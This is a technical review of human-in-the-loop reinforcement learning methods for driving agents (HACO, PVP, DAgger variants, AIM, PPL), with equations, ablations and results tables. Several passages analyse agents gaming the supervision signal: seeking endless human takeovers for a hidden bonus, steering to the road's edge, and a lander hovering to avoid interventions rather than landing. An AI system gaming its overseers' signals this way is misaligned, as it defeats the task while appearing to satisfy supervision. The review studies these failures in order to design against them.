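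HACO's average is reported with "± 0.04", but it comes from only three runs, so a conventional 95% interval is wider, from about 0.73 to 0.93. Results from later repetitions differ far more. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) obtained 0.83 with a steering wheel in *HAIM-DRL*, while Peng and colleagues obtained 0.14 with a keyboard.

The experiment also roughly indicates how much more supervision varied roads require. DecisionForce, the group that released HACO's code, considers 5,000 steps enough for its easier keyboard task on a single map. Training on 50 maps took six times as many. DecisionForce gives no success rate for the easier task, so the two agents may not have learned equally well.

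Li and colleagues placed the car by hand at many points in four traffic scenes and mapped the proxy values to see what they had captured. The values were low near a merging car and around a row of cones. Where the agent could pass another vehicle on either side, the values were much higher on the right-hand path. This matched the supervisor's preference, which a reward for progress along the road would not include. At a junction without clear lane markings, the values traced a boundary that wasn't visible on the road. These four scenes are only examples and don't show how often the values are right.

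### Removing parts of the method

Li and colleagues also tested three changes to the training, each in a single run.

As described earlier, the agent headed for the road's edge and never reached its destination when the takeover value was removed from the policy's objective. This behaviour is expected if human-driven steps act as a hidden reward.

A flat cost of 1 also led to a success rate of zero. Li and colleagues report that the agent stayed at its starting point, though its average return of 23 means it must have moved in at least some tests. They attribute the failure to late takeovers, which assign the full cost to correct actions and prevent the agent from learning to drive. The flat cost may also have been too large relative to the proxy values. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because replacing the cosine changed both which actions incurred a cost and how large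 that cost was.

Flat penalties can work in other methods. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step. Its agents learned simulated control tasks and manipulation on a real robot, and on average did two to three times as well as the best variants of DAgger. *RLIF* uses these numbers as an ordinary reward and doesn't rank the person's action above the agent's, so the penalty doesn't have to offset a hidden bonus for takeovers. Training can also start from some recorded data, which would give an agent a reason to move from the beginning.

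The remaining test changed the supervisor's habits instead of the algorithm. When the supervisor took over rarely and drove for a long stretch each time, the success rate was 0.40, which corresponds to about 0.9 failures per route, compared with 0.2 in the main experiment. Li and colleagues point out that long takeovers make the cost signal sparse. If a person drives for 2,000 steps in stretches of 20, the agent receives the takeover cost 100 times, but in stretches of 100 it receives it only 20 times. The hidden bonus applies to all 2,000 steps in both cases, so long takeovers also make relying on the person more attractive.

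The two zeros are probably not due to chance, because the three main runs varied so little. The 0.40 is less certain. The supervisor knew which style they were using, and a single run can't separate the effect of the style from that of the person or an unlucky session. If the result holds, HACO works best with a supervisor who steps in often and briefly, which demands closer attention than you would expect from its count of human-driven steps.

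### Learning from images in CARLA

In CARLA, the agent received a picture of the road from above, with different kinds of objects already marked. It had to learn to interpret this picture while learning to drive. Li and colleagues trained it in one town and tested it in another:

| Method | Training steps | Test success rate | Crash cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 8,000 | 0.35 | 11.8 |
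| PPO | 500,000 | 0.35 | 80.8 |

HACO needed about a sixtieth of PPO's steps, and Li and colleagues put the training time at 10 minutes. But PPO was a weak baseline, since SAC had done better than PPO in MetaDrive with the same number of steps and far fewer crashes. Li and colleagues also don't report the spread between runs or the number of human-driven steps for CARLA. Both agents failed about once per route, so the result shows fast early learning but not competent driving. The agent also never had to recognise a car or a pedestrian in a camera image, because the objects were already labelled in its input image.

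### Why the agent drives cautiously

Li and colleagues acknowledge that HACO's agents drive more conservatively than agents trained with a reward. They tend to go slowly and often give way at junctions. This is because a supervisor who sees danger usually slows down first, so the demonstrations contain a lot of braking and the ranking teaches the agent to prefer it. HACO's agent arrived as often as reward-shaped SAC's but earned about 10% less reward, which is consistent with this explanation because part of the reward is for speed.

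The penalty for takeovers may add to the caution. An agent that tries to overtake and misjudges the gap is penalized for the takeover that follows, while one that stays behind the slow car is not penalized unless the supervisor takes over. In HACO, only the supervisor can correct this, by also taking over when the agent is too slow.

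## How one correction teaches the agent about other states

When a person steers round a row of cones, the car has usually been heading for them for several seconds, but the correction covers only the steps that the person drove. To avoid the same takeover next time, the agent must also learn which earlier actions lead up to the manoeuvre, and the person has not demonstrated those. HACO spreads its proxy values to earlier steps, but its ranking does not limit those values, and it needs a second value function to stop the agent from seeking takeovers. *Learning from Active Human Involvement* (Peng et al.) introduces Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which also spreads values to earlier steps but replaces the ranking with two fixed scores.

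### Two labels and a value update

For each human-driven step, PVP labels the person's action a_h with +1 and the agent's rejected action a_n with −1, and fits the proxy value to these labels by minimising

$$J_{PV} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_n,a_h)\sim B_h}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a_h)-1\bigr)^2 + \bigl(Q(s,a_n)+1\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where B_h is a buffer of human-driven steps. The steps that the agent drove go into another buffer, B_n, without a label. They get their values from the usual value update, known as *temporal-difference learning*, with the reward left out as in HACO:

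$$J_{TD} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim B_h\cup B_n}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The full loss is the sum of the two. The computer can't try every combination of steering and acceleration to find the maximum, so for driving PVP builds on TD3, an off-policy algorithm that instead uses the action the policy would choose in the next state. A TD3 policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

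Suppose the agent has learned the person's manoeuvre at the cones, so the state where the manoeuvre begins has a score of 1. With γ = 0.99, the score of the action one step earlier moves towards 0.99. Ten steps earlier, the score is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and a hundred steps earlier it is about 0.37. If the agent would still choose the rejected action at the cones, the score of the action just before moves towards −0.99 instead. Each update carries a score back only one step, so it takes many updates to affect much earlier states. PVP makes one update per environment step with a batch of 100 stored steps, so it uses each stored step about 100 times on average.

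### Why a reward for takeovers fails

The simpler method of keeping ordinary reinforcement learning and giving a reward of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the rejected one fails because a value update requires the state that followed each action, and the car never carried out the rejected one. Observing that state would mean driving into the cones. Only the +1 can be used, and the agent receives it for every human-driven step, however bad its own proposal was. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless takeover is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, which the agent can collect by misbehaving until the person never gives back control. This explains the failed preliminary experiment described earlier.

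PVP's −1 doesn't require a next state, because it labels the value directly. The +1 is also a label, so it doesn't accumulate over time. If the two losses have equal weight, the value q of endless human driving settles at about 0.99, the solution of q = (1 + 0.99q)/2. In HACO, the ranking acts like a bonus of ½ per human-driven step, so q = ½ + 0.99q and the value is 50. This is why HACO has to penalize takeovers and PVP doesn't.

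A weaker incentive remains in PVP. Once the agent has learned the manoeuvre at the cones, the action that brought the car there gets a proxy value of 0.99, while an action that kept the car in a clear lane, ten steps from the nearest human-driven state, gets only 0.90. The proxy value therefore partly measures how close the car is to a place where a person has driven.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such a leak in a toy example, where an agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid and earns a bonus whenever an imperfect expert takes over. With a single value function, the bonus spread to all the squares the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. *Q-OIL* fixes this by training one value function on the task reward alone and using its estimates for the next state, so that the bonus stays where the takeover happened. PVP can't use this fix because it has no task reward,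 so there would be no value to carry back to earlier states. The leak probably matters less in PVP, because values don't rise much above 1 and people also do much of the ordinary driving, so being close to human driving is often a reasonable sign of being in a good position.

### Bounded and unbounded scores

Write q_h for the value of the person's action and q_n for the value of the agent's. Multiplying out PVP's labelling loss gives

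$$(q_h-1)^2+(q_n+1)^2 \;=\; 2\,(q_n-q_h) + q_h^2+q_n^2+2$$

PVP's loss includes the term 2(q_n − q_h), which is twice HACO's ranking term, and squared terms that keep both values small. The loss reaches zero when q_h is 1 and q_n is −1. HACO's ranking term keeps falling as the gap between the values widens, so training keeps raising the value of whatever the person did. If the person jerked the controls, the agent quickly learns to do the same.

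Peng and colleagues compared the two methods with three control devices, using 40,000 steps each time:

| Device | PVP: human-driven steps | PVP: training crashes | PVP: test success | HACO: human-driven steps | HACO: test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 10,300 | 12 | 0.81 | 21,200 | 0.36 |
| Gamepad | 7,400 | 21 | 0.92 | 28,400 | 0.00 |
| Keyboard | 14,600 | 77 | 0.86 | 19,200 | 0.14 |

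HACO failed completely with the gamepad, whose users tended to push the stick to its limits, and did best with the wheel. This fits the explanation, but the methods also differ in how they sample data and in whether the agent's policy is random. Peng and colleagues isolated the loss better in a CARLA test, where putting the unbounded ranking back into PVP cut the success rate from 0.73 to 0.27, even though the person drove more.

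### Equal shares of human and agent driving

As the agent improves, the human takes over less often, so a random batch contains fewer human-driven steps. PVP therefore draws half of every batch from the human-driven steps and half from the agent's own. If a person has driven 1,200 of 20,000 steps, a batch of 100 contains 50 human-driven steps instead of the 6 or so expected from random sampling.

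Short manoeuvres benefit most when a correction also teaches the agent about other states. Peng and colleagues describe agents that failed to pull away at the start of a drive, even though the human supervisor had shown them how several times. Pulling away takes only a moment, so few of the stored steps include it.

In CARLA, PVP's success rate fell to 0.33 without sampling in equal shares. The person also drove fewer steps in that run (2,800 compared with 6,600), so the change in sampling may not account for the whole drop. Removing the agent's own steps from the training data also gave a success rate of 0.33, again with less human driving.

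Because the agent often reuses the person's actions, those actions should be consistent. Suppose a person passes an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next, each time overruling an agent that proposed the other side. Each action then has one label of +1 and one of −1, so both values settle near zero. In the notes to metadriverse's *pvp*, the published code for the method, the developer recommends always behaving the same way and gives the example of walking anticlockwise round every room of a grid puzzle.

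### Results in three driving simulators

The main MetaDrive experiment used a keyboard and tested the agents on new scenes:

| Method | Environment steps | Human-driven steps | Training crashes | Test success rate | Crash cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 0.857 ± 0.04 | 0.90 |
| PVP without propagation | 40,500 | 13,500 | 70 | 0.22 | 1.28 |
| PVP with the simulator's reward | 40,000 | 12,800 | 30 | 0.755 | 0.77 |
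| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 0.465 | 1.46 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 0.045 | 1.98 |
| TD3, no person | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.47 |

The trained PVP agent reached its destination more often than TD3, the algorithm it builds on, with 1/25 of the training steps and about 1/23 of the training crashes. But it had almost twice as many crashes per test drive as TD3. During training, a person also had to drive for 24 minutes and watch for the other 42 minutes.

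Without propagation, the agent learned from the labels alone and reached its destination in 22% of test drives instead of 86%, with a similar amount of human driving. This is strong evidence that a correction has to affect other states to be useful, although the ablation appears to be a single run. Propagation is not enough by itself, since HACO also propagates its values and succeeded in only 14% of test drives with the same device.

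Adding the simulator's reward didn't help the agent reach its destination more often. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. The reward and the human takeovers may also have trained the agent towards values on different scales. A car at 36 km/h earns about 1.05 points per step, so with γ = 0.99 a long drive at that speed is worth about 105. Unless the researchers rescaled the reward, one part of the loss pulled the value of a human action towards 1 while the other pulled it towards 105. The agent did crash slightly less in tests with the reward, so the result doesn't show that rewards and takeovers are incompatible.

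In CARLA, PVP reached a success rate of 0.73 after 24,000 steps, of which the person drove 6,600. IWR reached 0.60 from 5,700 human-driven steps, and the clone reached 0.20 from 5,000. PPO and TD3 still had a success rate of zero after a million steps. PPO's result is partly due to the set-up, because Li and colleagues' PPO agent reached 0.35 in CARLA after half as many steps. The success rates of the single runs are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each agent had 15 test drives and that PVP would have completed only about two more than IWR.

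The shortest session took place in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. PVP learned to drive there in 16 minutes and 20,000 steps, while TD3 needed 300,000 steps for a similar result. The person drove for 1,200 of PVP's steps, or 40 seconds at the game's 30 steps a second. The test was small, with two training scenes and one test scene, and Peng and colleagues scored the agent by how much of the route it completed.

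### When silence does not mean approval

Peng and colleagues assume that a step without a takeover matches the person's preferences. PVP applies this assumption cautiously by giving an accepted action a discounted score from the next state rather than a label of +1. Still, PVP can learn that an accepted action was bad only from a later correction.

Suppose the car clips a cone while the supervisor is looking away, then continues normally. If the next state is worth 0.90, clipping the cone gets a value of 0.89, the same as missing the cone and reaching an equally good state. The simulator counts the crash, but PVP never receives the count.

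Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they need an attentive supervisor, and their bound on unwanted actions during training includes lapses:

$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\,\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

κ is the share of steps at which the agent does something unwanted and the person doesn't take over, ε is the person's own error rate, and ψ is the takeover rate. With κ and ε at 0.001, ψ = 0.37 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.14. A tenfold rise in the person's driving errors raises it to 0.47, and a tenfold rise in missed takeovers raises it to 1.04. The formula assumes that people make no more errors during takeovers than on average, which is doubtful because takeovers happen at difficult moments. Without that assumption, ψ drops out of the formula and the bound rises from 0.14 to 0.20.

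The later driving methods in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) and *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) replace the single proxy value with a distribution of values, but they still use the steps where the human did not intervene as evidence of human preferences.

Even an attentive person may miss a bad action that has no visible consequence. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm for about 200,000 steps, and scored the robot's actions with a value function trained on each task. Its actions just before takeovers were hardly worse than its actions at other times. People took over when the robot had made no progress for a while. A model based on recent progress predicted takeovers better than one based on single actions, but only 17.5% of its predicted takeovers happened. The lack of a takeover at any one step is therefore weak evidence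 about whether the action at that step was good.

In the same recordings, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. PVP would have scored the person's action higher every time, which casts doubt on its labels. Labels for driving are probably more reliable, since steering a car is more familiar than moving a robot arm with a 3D mouse, and a person who brakes before a collision is clearly right.

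*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of everyday trips in which drivers regularly corrected a speed assistant in a few particular bends but not in similar ones. The paper's system therefore changes the speed only where the driver stepped in. In a simulator study with 43 participants, satisfaction rose and participants intervened less often. PVP's neural network instead generalises to similar bends, where it will combine the correction in one bend with the lack of correction in the next.

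The timing of takeovers can matter a lot. Luo and colleagues tested a method that learns from when takeovers happen and doesn't assume that the expert's actions are good. On a task where a simulated hand rotates a pen, the average score was 78 when the expert stepped in at bad actions and 35 when takeovers came at random. PVP should be less sensitive to timing because it also learns from what the person does.

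The premise also fails when the driving is merely tolerable. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the chance of a takeover as

$$\Phi\Bigl(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\bigl[Q(s,a')\bigr] - c\Bigr)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, π̂ is what the person expects the robot to do and c is the effort of stepping in. With c = 1, a person whose own action would be half a point better stays silent 69% of the time. At a difference of two points, they stay silent 16% of the time. Silence then means that the expected improvement wasn't worth the effort. A person who wrongly expects the car to brake will also stay silent. Agents trained with this model did at least as well as the alternatives on four simulated tasks, but the simulated supervisors followed the same model, which gave the method an advantage.

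An agent can also avoid takeovers without doing its job. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) give the example of a lunar lander whose supervisor stops it only when it descends too fast near the ground. The agent learned to stay in the air instead of landing. They measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies that both keep takeovers to a minimum. The difference is zero if the supervisor rejects every action except the best one, but a supervisor who steps in only before collisions can't distinguish a car that crawls along from one that drives well. Where takeovers don't determine what the agent should do, Pronovost and colleagues keep it close to an earlier policy, such as a behaviour clone.

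PVP has the person's demonstrations to help with this, but only from places where the person took over. Peng and colleagues told the person to step in whenever the car did something the person would not have done, so the absence of a takeover is more informative. This instruction also leads to more takeovers, and may be one reason the person at the keyboard drove for 37% of the session.

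## How to spend less human time

The person who trained PVP's agent with a keyboard drove for 24 minutes and watched for another 42. A better method could shorten the driving, shorten the watching, or end the session sooner by teaching the agent more with each correction. These savings can conflict. For example, if an agent signals when it needs help, its supervisor is free for most of the session but may have to drive more than if they had watched constantly.

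### When the person decides

Human-gated methods leave the switch to the person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, write the rule as

$$g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \notin P \\ 0 & \text{if } s \in P \end{cases}$$

where P is the set of states that the person considers safe. The person drives whenever g(s) is 1. Nobody has to define P in advance, because the person simply takes the wheel when worried and gives it back when satisfied.

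Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger to give people uninterrupted control during a takeover. When DAgger switches between person and agent at random, the car seems to respond late to the wheel, and people tend to overcorrect. In a simulated task of weaving between parked cars, their DAgger agent became less stable in later rounds, when the person had control less of the time. They suspect the person's steering had got worse. The HG-DAgger agent learned faster and more steadily.

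HG-DAgger clones the human-driven steps and discards the rest. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which also clones the agent's own steps but draws half of each batch from the human-driven ones. If the person drove 1,000 of 10,000 steps, each human-driven step counts nine times as much as an agent-driven one. Cloning its own steps keeps the new agent close to the previous version, so it still reaches the places where the person has shown it what to do. But the agent also copies the actions that led up to each takeover. PVP also draws half of each batch from the human-driven steps, but it doesn't clone the agent's steps.

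*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which learns from when a person takes over. EIL assumes that the agent's value for a state and action should be above a "good enough" level if the person leaves the agent alone, and that it had fallen below that level if the person takes over. The agent only has to learn where this boundary lies, which takes less data than learning the best action everywhere. In a driving task, an agent trained with EIL learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

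With all three methods, the person drives less than they would for a full recording but has to watch every step. Kelly and colleagues say HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

### When the agent asks

Human takeovers can also show when an agent should have asked for help. Kelly and colleagues built their agent from several neural networks and measured its *doubt*, the amount by which the networks' outputs differ. They recorded the doubt at every takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. When the trained agent started from simulated states where its doubt was above this threshold, it collided 12 times as often per metre as when it started from states where its doubt was below it. They used the threshold only to assess the finished agent, but a robot-gated method could use a similar one to trigger requests for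 help.

SafeDAgger, an earlier robot-gated method, predicts the agent's errors instead of measuring its uncertainty. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a second network to predict whether the agent's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert drives. The second network needs the expert's actions for training but not to make predictions, so the expert labels only the states the network flags. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed fewer labels than DAgger and drove more laps without crashing. The expert was a program with exact knowledge of the track, while the agent saw only camera images.

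A fixed limit on steering error has an obvious weakness, which Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, point out. The same error may be harmless on an open road and dangerous beside a wall. In EnsembleDAgger, the agent therefore acts only if two conditions hold:

$$\lVert \bar a_n - a_h \rVert^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2 \le \chi$$

Here ā_n is the average action of the agent's networks, a_h is the expert's action, and σ² is the variance between the networks' actions. Checking the first condition requires the expert's action, so the expert still has to pay attention. The computer can check the second condition without the expert, and Menda and colleagues found that using variance alone worked better than using action difference alone on their control tasks.

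Doubt misses mistakes that all the networks share. Since they learn from the same data, they can agree on a wrong action. A state can also be familiar and still difficult. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, designed for robot arms, therefore also estimates the risk of failure:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q_G(s,a)$$

where Q_G is a learned estimate of the chance of reaching the goal, discounted for the time it takes. The agent asks for help if either its doubt or its risk is too high. The person sets a budget α, say 1%, and the computer places each threshold so that 1% of the states the agent has visited lie above it. With 1,000 stored states, the tenth-highest risk is roughly the threshold. Control returns to the agent only when its action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below the median, so takeovers are longer and less frequent.

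Fewer takeovers matter because each one interrupts the person. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where C is the number of takeovers per episode, I is the number of steps the person drives in each, and L is the time lost in switching, also in steps. When they trained a simulated arm to thread a ring over a peg, SafeDAgger called for 3.9 takeovers and 20 human-controlled steps per episode. ThriftyDAgger called for 0.9 takeovers and 44 steps. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if a switch costs more than about eight steps. It also produced a much better agent, with a success rate of 73% compared with 24%.

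Robot-gating is most useful when the supervisor has other work to do. Ten participants supervised three simulated robot arms at once. With ThriftyDAgger, they could play a memory card game between requests for help, and the arms completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 under HG-DAgger, where participants had to watch all three arms and couldn't play. But arms that had requested help sometimes had to wait for it, standing idle for 26 steps on average. Such a wait is usually safe for a robot arm but not for a car in moving traffic.

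### Predicting where the expert would step in

The *Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (AIM), the robot-gated method that Cai and colleagues tested with 2,000 watched steps, learns directly from takeovers when to ask. It trains a score Q^I(s, a) that should be high where the expert would reject the agent's action:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(Q^I(s,a_h)+1\bigr)^2\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[f(a_n,a_h)\,\bigl(Q^I(s,a_n)-1\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

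The states come from the expert's driving, and a_n is the action the current agent would take in each state. The function f is 1 if the squared distance between a_n and the expert's action exceeds a limit ε, and 0 otherwise. These are PVP's two labels with the signs reversed, but AIM uses the score only to decide who drives. The agent learns to drive by behavior cloning on the steps the expert drove.

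Suppose the expert brakes and steers left at a row of cones, (0.4, −0.3), while the agent would accelerate straight ahead, (0, 0.5). If ε is 0.1, the agent's action gets the label +1 because the squared distance between the two actions, 0.80, is greater than ε. After some training, the agent proposes (0.3, −0.2), which is only 0.02 away, so its action no longer gets that label. The new action also resembles the expert's, which has the label −1, so its score falls and the agent becomes less likely to request help.

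AIM uses the same value update as PVP to carry high scores back to earlier steps, so the agent can ask for help before it reaches the cones. Without this update, the agent's success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.57.

The agent requests help when its score exceeds β, the 95th percentile of the current agent's scores in the states where it has driven. The expert then drives until the agent's action is within ε of the expert's. AIM needs examples to start with, so the expert supervises the first two drives in the human-gated way.

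The threshold β is a percentile, so it falls when scores fall generally, and lower scores alone don't reduce requests. Requests become rare only if the agent no longer enters the kinds of states that make up the highest-scoring 5% of those stored. Cai and colleagues showed that this can happen on a simple road with cones and one barrier. After 2,000 steps their agent requested help only near the obstacles, after 3,000 it passed the barrier without help, and after 4,000 it stopped requesting help. A ThriftyDAgger agent was still requesting help near the obstacles after 4,000 steps.

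In the main experiment, each method could use 2,000 watched steps, and a trained network played the expert:

| Method | Who decides | Environment steps | Expert-driven steps | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Agent | 7,700 | 1,900 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 9,500 | 2,000 | 0.58 ± 0.03 |
| EnsembleDAgger | Agent | 3,600 | 2,000 | 0.60 ± 0.09 |
| PVP | Expert | 2,000 | 400 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
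| HG-DAgger | Expert | 2,000 | 900 | 0.61 ± 0.07 |

AIM made the best use of its expert's attention and almost matched the expert's success rate of 0.84. It had about 0.2 failures per route, compared with 0.5 for PVP. But its expert drove nearly five times as many steps as PVP's, so anyone who finds driving more tiring than watching might prefer PVP.

PVP also had about a quarter as much experience. Cai and colleagues' other measurements suggest that the two methods perform similarly when they have the same amount. After 5,000 environment steps, both agents deviated from the expert about equally often in states that called for hard braking or a sharp turn. The expert steps that the two methods collected also trained about equally good clones. AIM's advantage over PVP therefore comes mainly from not counting the steps that nobody watches. (Cai and colleagues state that they trained the agents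 of all interactive baselines by cloning, in which case the PVP in this comparison is not quite the published algorithm.)

AIM outperformed ThriftyDAgger even though ThriftyDAgger had more experience and as much expert driving, probably because AIM requested help in more useful places. In one example, the car in front of the agent turned suddenly. The expert considered a takeover necessary, but the variance between the networks stayed below the threshold for requesting help. Later, the variance triggered a request in a bend that the agent could already handle.

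### The steps nobody watches

In AIM's 7,700-step session, nobody watched the agent for about 5,700 steps, or nine and a half minutes of driving. Cai and colleagues' comparison of the methods omits training crashes, so it doesn't show how often the agent crashed because it didn't ask for help.

AIM also doesn't learn directly from such a crash, because it receives no reward or crash signal and labels only states in which the expert has driven. If the score is wrongly low just before a collision, AIM doesn't call the expert, and the state gets no label. The score can still rise later if the expert happens to drive in similar states. A human-gated method can also miss these states when its supervisor looks away, but a robot-gated method misses them whenever the agent is overconfident.

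Requests would also take a person more time than they took the stand-in expert, a network that can take over and stop at once. If the agent asked for help at about 5% of the 5,800 steps it drove, it made some 290 requests, and the expert drove for six or seven steps each time, which is well under a second. A person who has been doing something else would first have to look at the road and work out what is happening. If this took three seconds, 290 requests would take 8,700 steps of attention on top of the 2,000 that Cai and colleagues counted. The number of requests is a rough estimate, but the conclusion holds unless the estimate is far too high. With a person, AIM would need longer and rarer takeovers, like ThriftyDAgger's.

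The agent would also need to ask for help earlier. AIM learns to predict where an expert would intervene, and experts who are already watching can intervene late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), which includes an unprotected left turn at a simulated junction, experts sometimes saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover. An agent that learned to ask at the moment those experts acted would leave an inattentive person no time to respond.

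Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a competent expert and didn't test AIM with people. Their result is good evidence that a learned score can identify situations where it is useful for an expert to drive, but we don't yet know how much human time this saves.

### Learning from the path the car did not take

*Predictive Preference Learning* (PPL), the method used in the 12-minute session with the game controller, still requires a person to watch but is designed to get more from each correction. The screen shows the path the car would take if the agent held its current action for the next ten steps. Once a second, the person decides whether to drive or leave the agent in control.

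A supervisor who takes over early keeps the car safe but deprives the agent of data from more dangerous situations. Suppose the car is heading towards a row of cones, and the supervisor steers left while there is still plenty of room. The recorded correction shows what to do at that distance, but when the agent later drives alone and gets closer to the cones, it is in a situation the data doesn't cover.

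PPL fills the gap with predicted states. At each human-driven step, the computer simulates the next L steps as if the agent had carried out its own action a_n throughout. With L = 4, the car would have been one, two, three and four metres closer to the cones. The computer stores a preference for the person's action over the agent's in the present state and in each of the four predicted states. One human-driven step therefore gives five comparisons, and 2,900 steps give 14,500.

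Cai and colleagues train the agent on these comparisons together with ordinary cloning:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde s,a_h,a_n)}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s) - \beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s)\bigr)\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h)}\bigl[\log\pi(a_h\mid s)\bigr]$$

Here s̃ is a present or predicted state, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the constant β is 0.1 (unrelated to AIM's threshold). If the agent gives both actions equal probability, one comparison contributes a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.58 when the person's action is ten times as likely as the agent's, and to 0.41 when it is a thousand times as likely. It never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. The cloning term stops the agent from drifting too far from what the person did.

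### How far ahead a correction remains valid

PPL assumes that the action a person chose for the present state would still be better than the agent's action a few steps later. This assumption becomes less certain with each further step. A gentle left turn may clear the cones if it starts 15 metres away but hit them if it starts 5 metres away.

A short horizon L gives reliable comparisons but covers few of the dangerous states that the agent may reach. A long one covers more of them with less reliable comparisons. Cai and colleagues express this trade-off in a bound on how much worse the agent is than the person:

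$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) = O\bigl(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\bigr)$$

Here ε measures how well training has minimised the preference loss. δ_pref measures how much the stored pairs of actions differ from those the person and agent would choose in each state, and δ_dist measures how much the stored states differ from those the agent visits. Increasing L should raise δ_pref and lower δ_dist.

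The bound explains the trade-off but can't be used to choose L. Its full version includes the term √(βM²/8), where M is the largest difference between the log-probabilities of any two actions. If an agent's steering has a standard deviation of 0.1, an action 0.5 away from its preferred one makes M at least 12.5. With β = 0.1, the term is then at least 1.4. The policies can differ by at most 1 on this scale, so the bound is uninformative even if every other error is zero.

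Cai and colleagues found the best horizon, L, by experiment. In MetaDrive, success rose as L went from 2 to 4 steps and declined at longer horizons. With any horizon from 3 to 5 steps, PPL did better after 10,000 training steps than PVP did after 15,000. In a task where a robot places a metal ring over a peg, the best value was 6, so the right horizon depends on the task. It should also depend on speed, because four steps cover 4 metres at 36 km/h and 12 metres at 108 km/h.

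### Results with people, and what produced them

Five people with driving licences took part in the human experiment. After 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them driven by a person, the PPL agent completed 76% of its test drives on new roads, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The PVP agent completed 46% after the same number of steps, 4,900 of them driven by a person. In one recorded PPL session, the person drove only about 1,800 steps.

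PPL saves both driving time and total time, but the person still has to watch from beginning to end. The displayed path should make watching easier because the person no longer has to imagine where the car is going, but no published ablation removes the display, so its effect on people is unknown.

Cai and colleagues tested the learning method more thoroughly, with a network as the expert. The network took over whenever the predicted path contained a crash or left the road, or when the car was too slow. It used the same rule for every method, so differences in how the agents learned are easier to see. Each version had 10,000 steps:

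| Version | Expert-driven steps | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full PPL | 1,800 | 0.81 |
| Simple vehicle model predicts the path | 1,900 | 0.78 |
| Cloning only | 2,000 | 0.42 |
| Preferences only | 5,800 | 0.04 |
| Cloning the expert's action in predicted states | 1,900 | 0.36 |
| Random action in place of the expert's | 2,200 | 0.45 |
| Random action in place of the agent's | 2,300 | 0.38 |

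Adding preferences to cloning nearly doubled the success rate and required slightly less expert driving. Training on preferences alone failed, and the expert had to drive for more than half of the session. The agent probably needs the cloning term because it can satisfy a comparison by making the rejected action very unlikely, without learning a good one.

Copying the expert's action in the predicted states was no better than ordinary cloning. This makes sense if the action is often slightly wrong for those states. Four steps later, it may no longer be exactly right but still be better than the agent's own action. So PPL's benefit depends on comparing the two actions, not just on having more states to learn from. Cai and colleagues don't report the spread of these results, so the small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.42 and 0.81 is large.

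The choice of preference loss also matters. Two other published losses, IPO and SLiC-HF, gave success rates of 0.35 and 0.32. A third, DPO, reached 0.80, but it needed a separate reference agent cloned from 10,000 expert steps, and collecting those steps uses the expert time the method is meant to save.

### When the prediction is wrong

In most of these experiments, the simulator itself predicted the path, so the prediction was unusually good. A real car would need its own model. When Cai and colleagues tried a model that calculates only the car's own motion and assumes that all other vehicles stand still, the success rate fell only from 0.81 to 0.78.

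That assumption can be badly wrong over one second. If the agent follows 8 metres behind another car and both travel at 36 km/h, the model moves only the agent forward 10 metres and predicts a collision that won't happen. It can also miss a car that is about to cut in. These errors apparently caused few problems in MetaDrive, since the expert drove barely more than before, but dense traffic would be a harder test.

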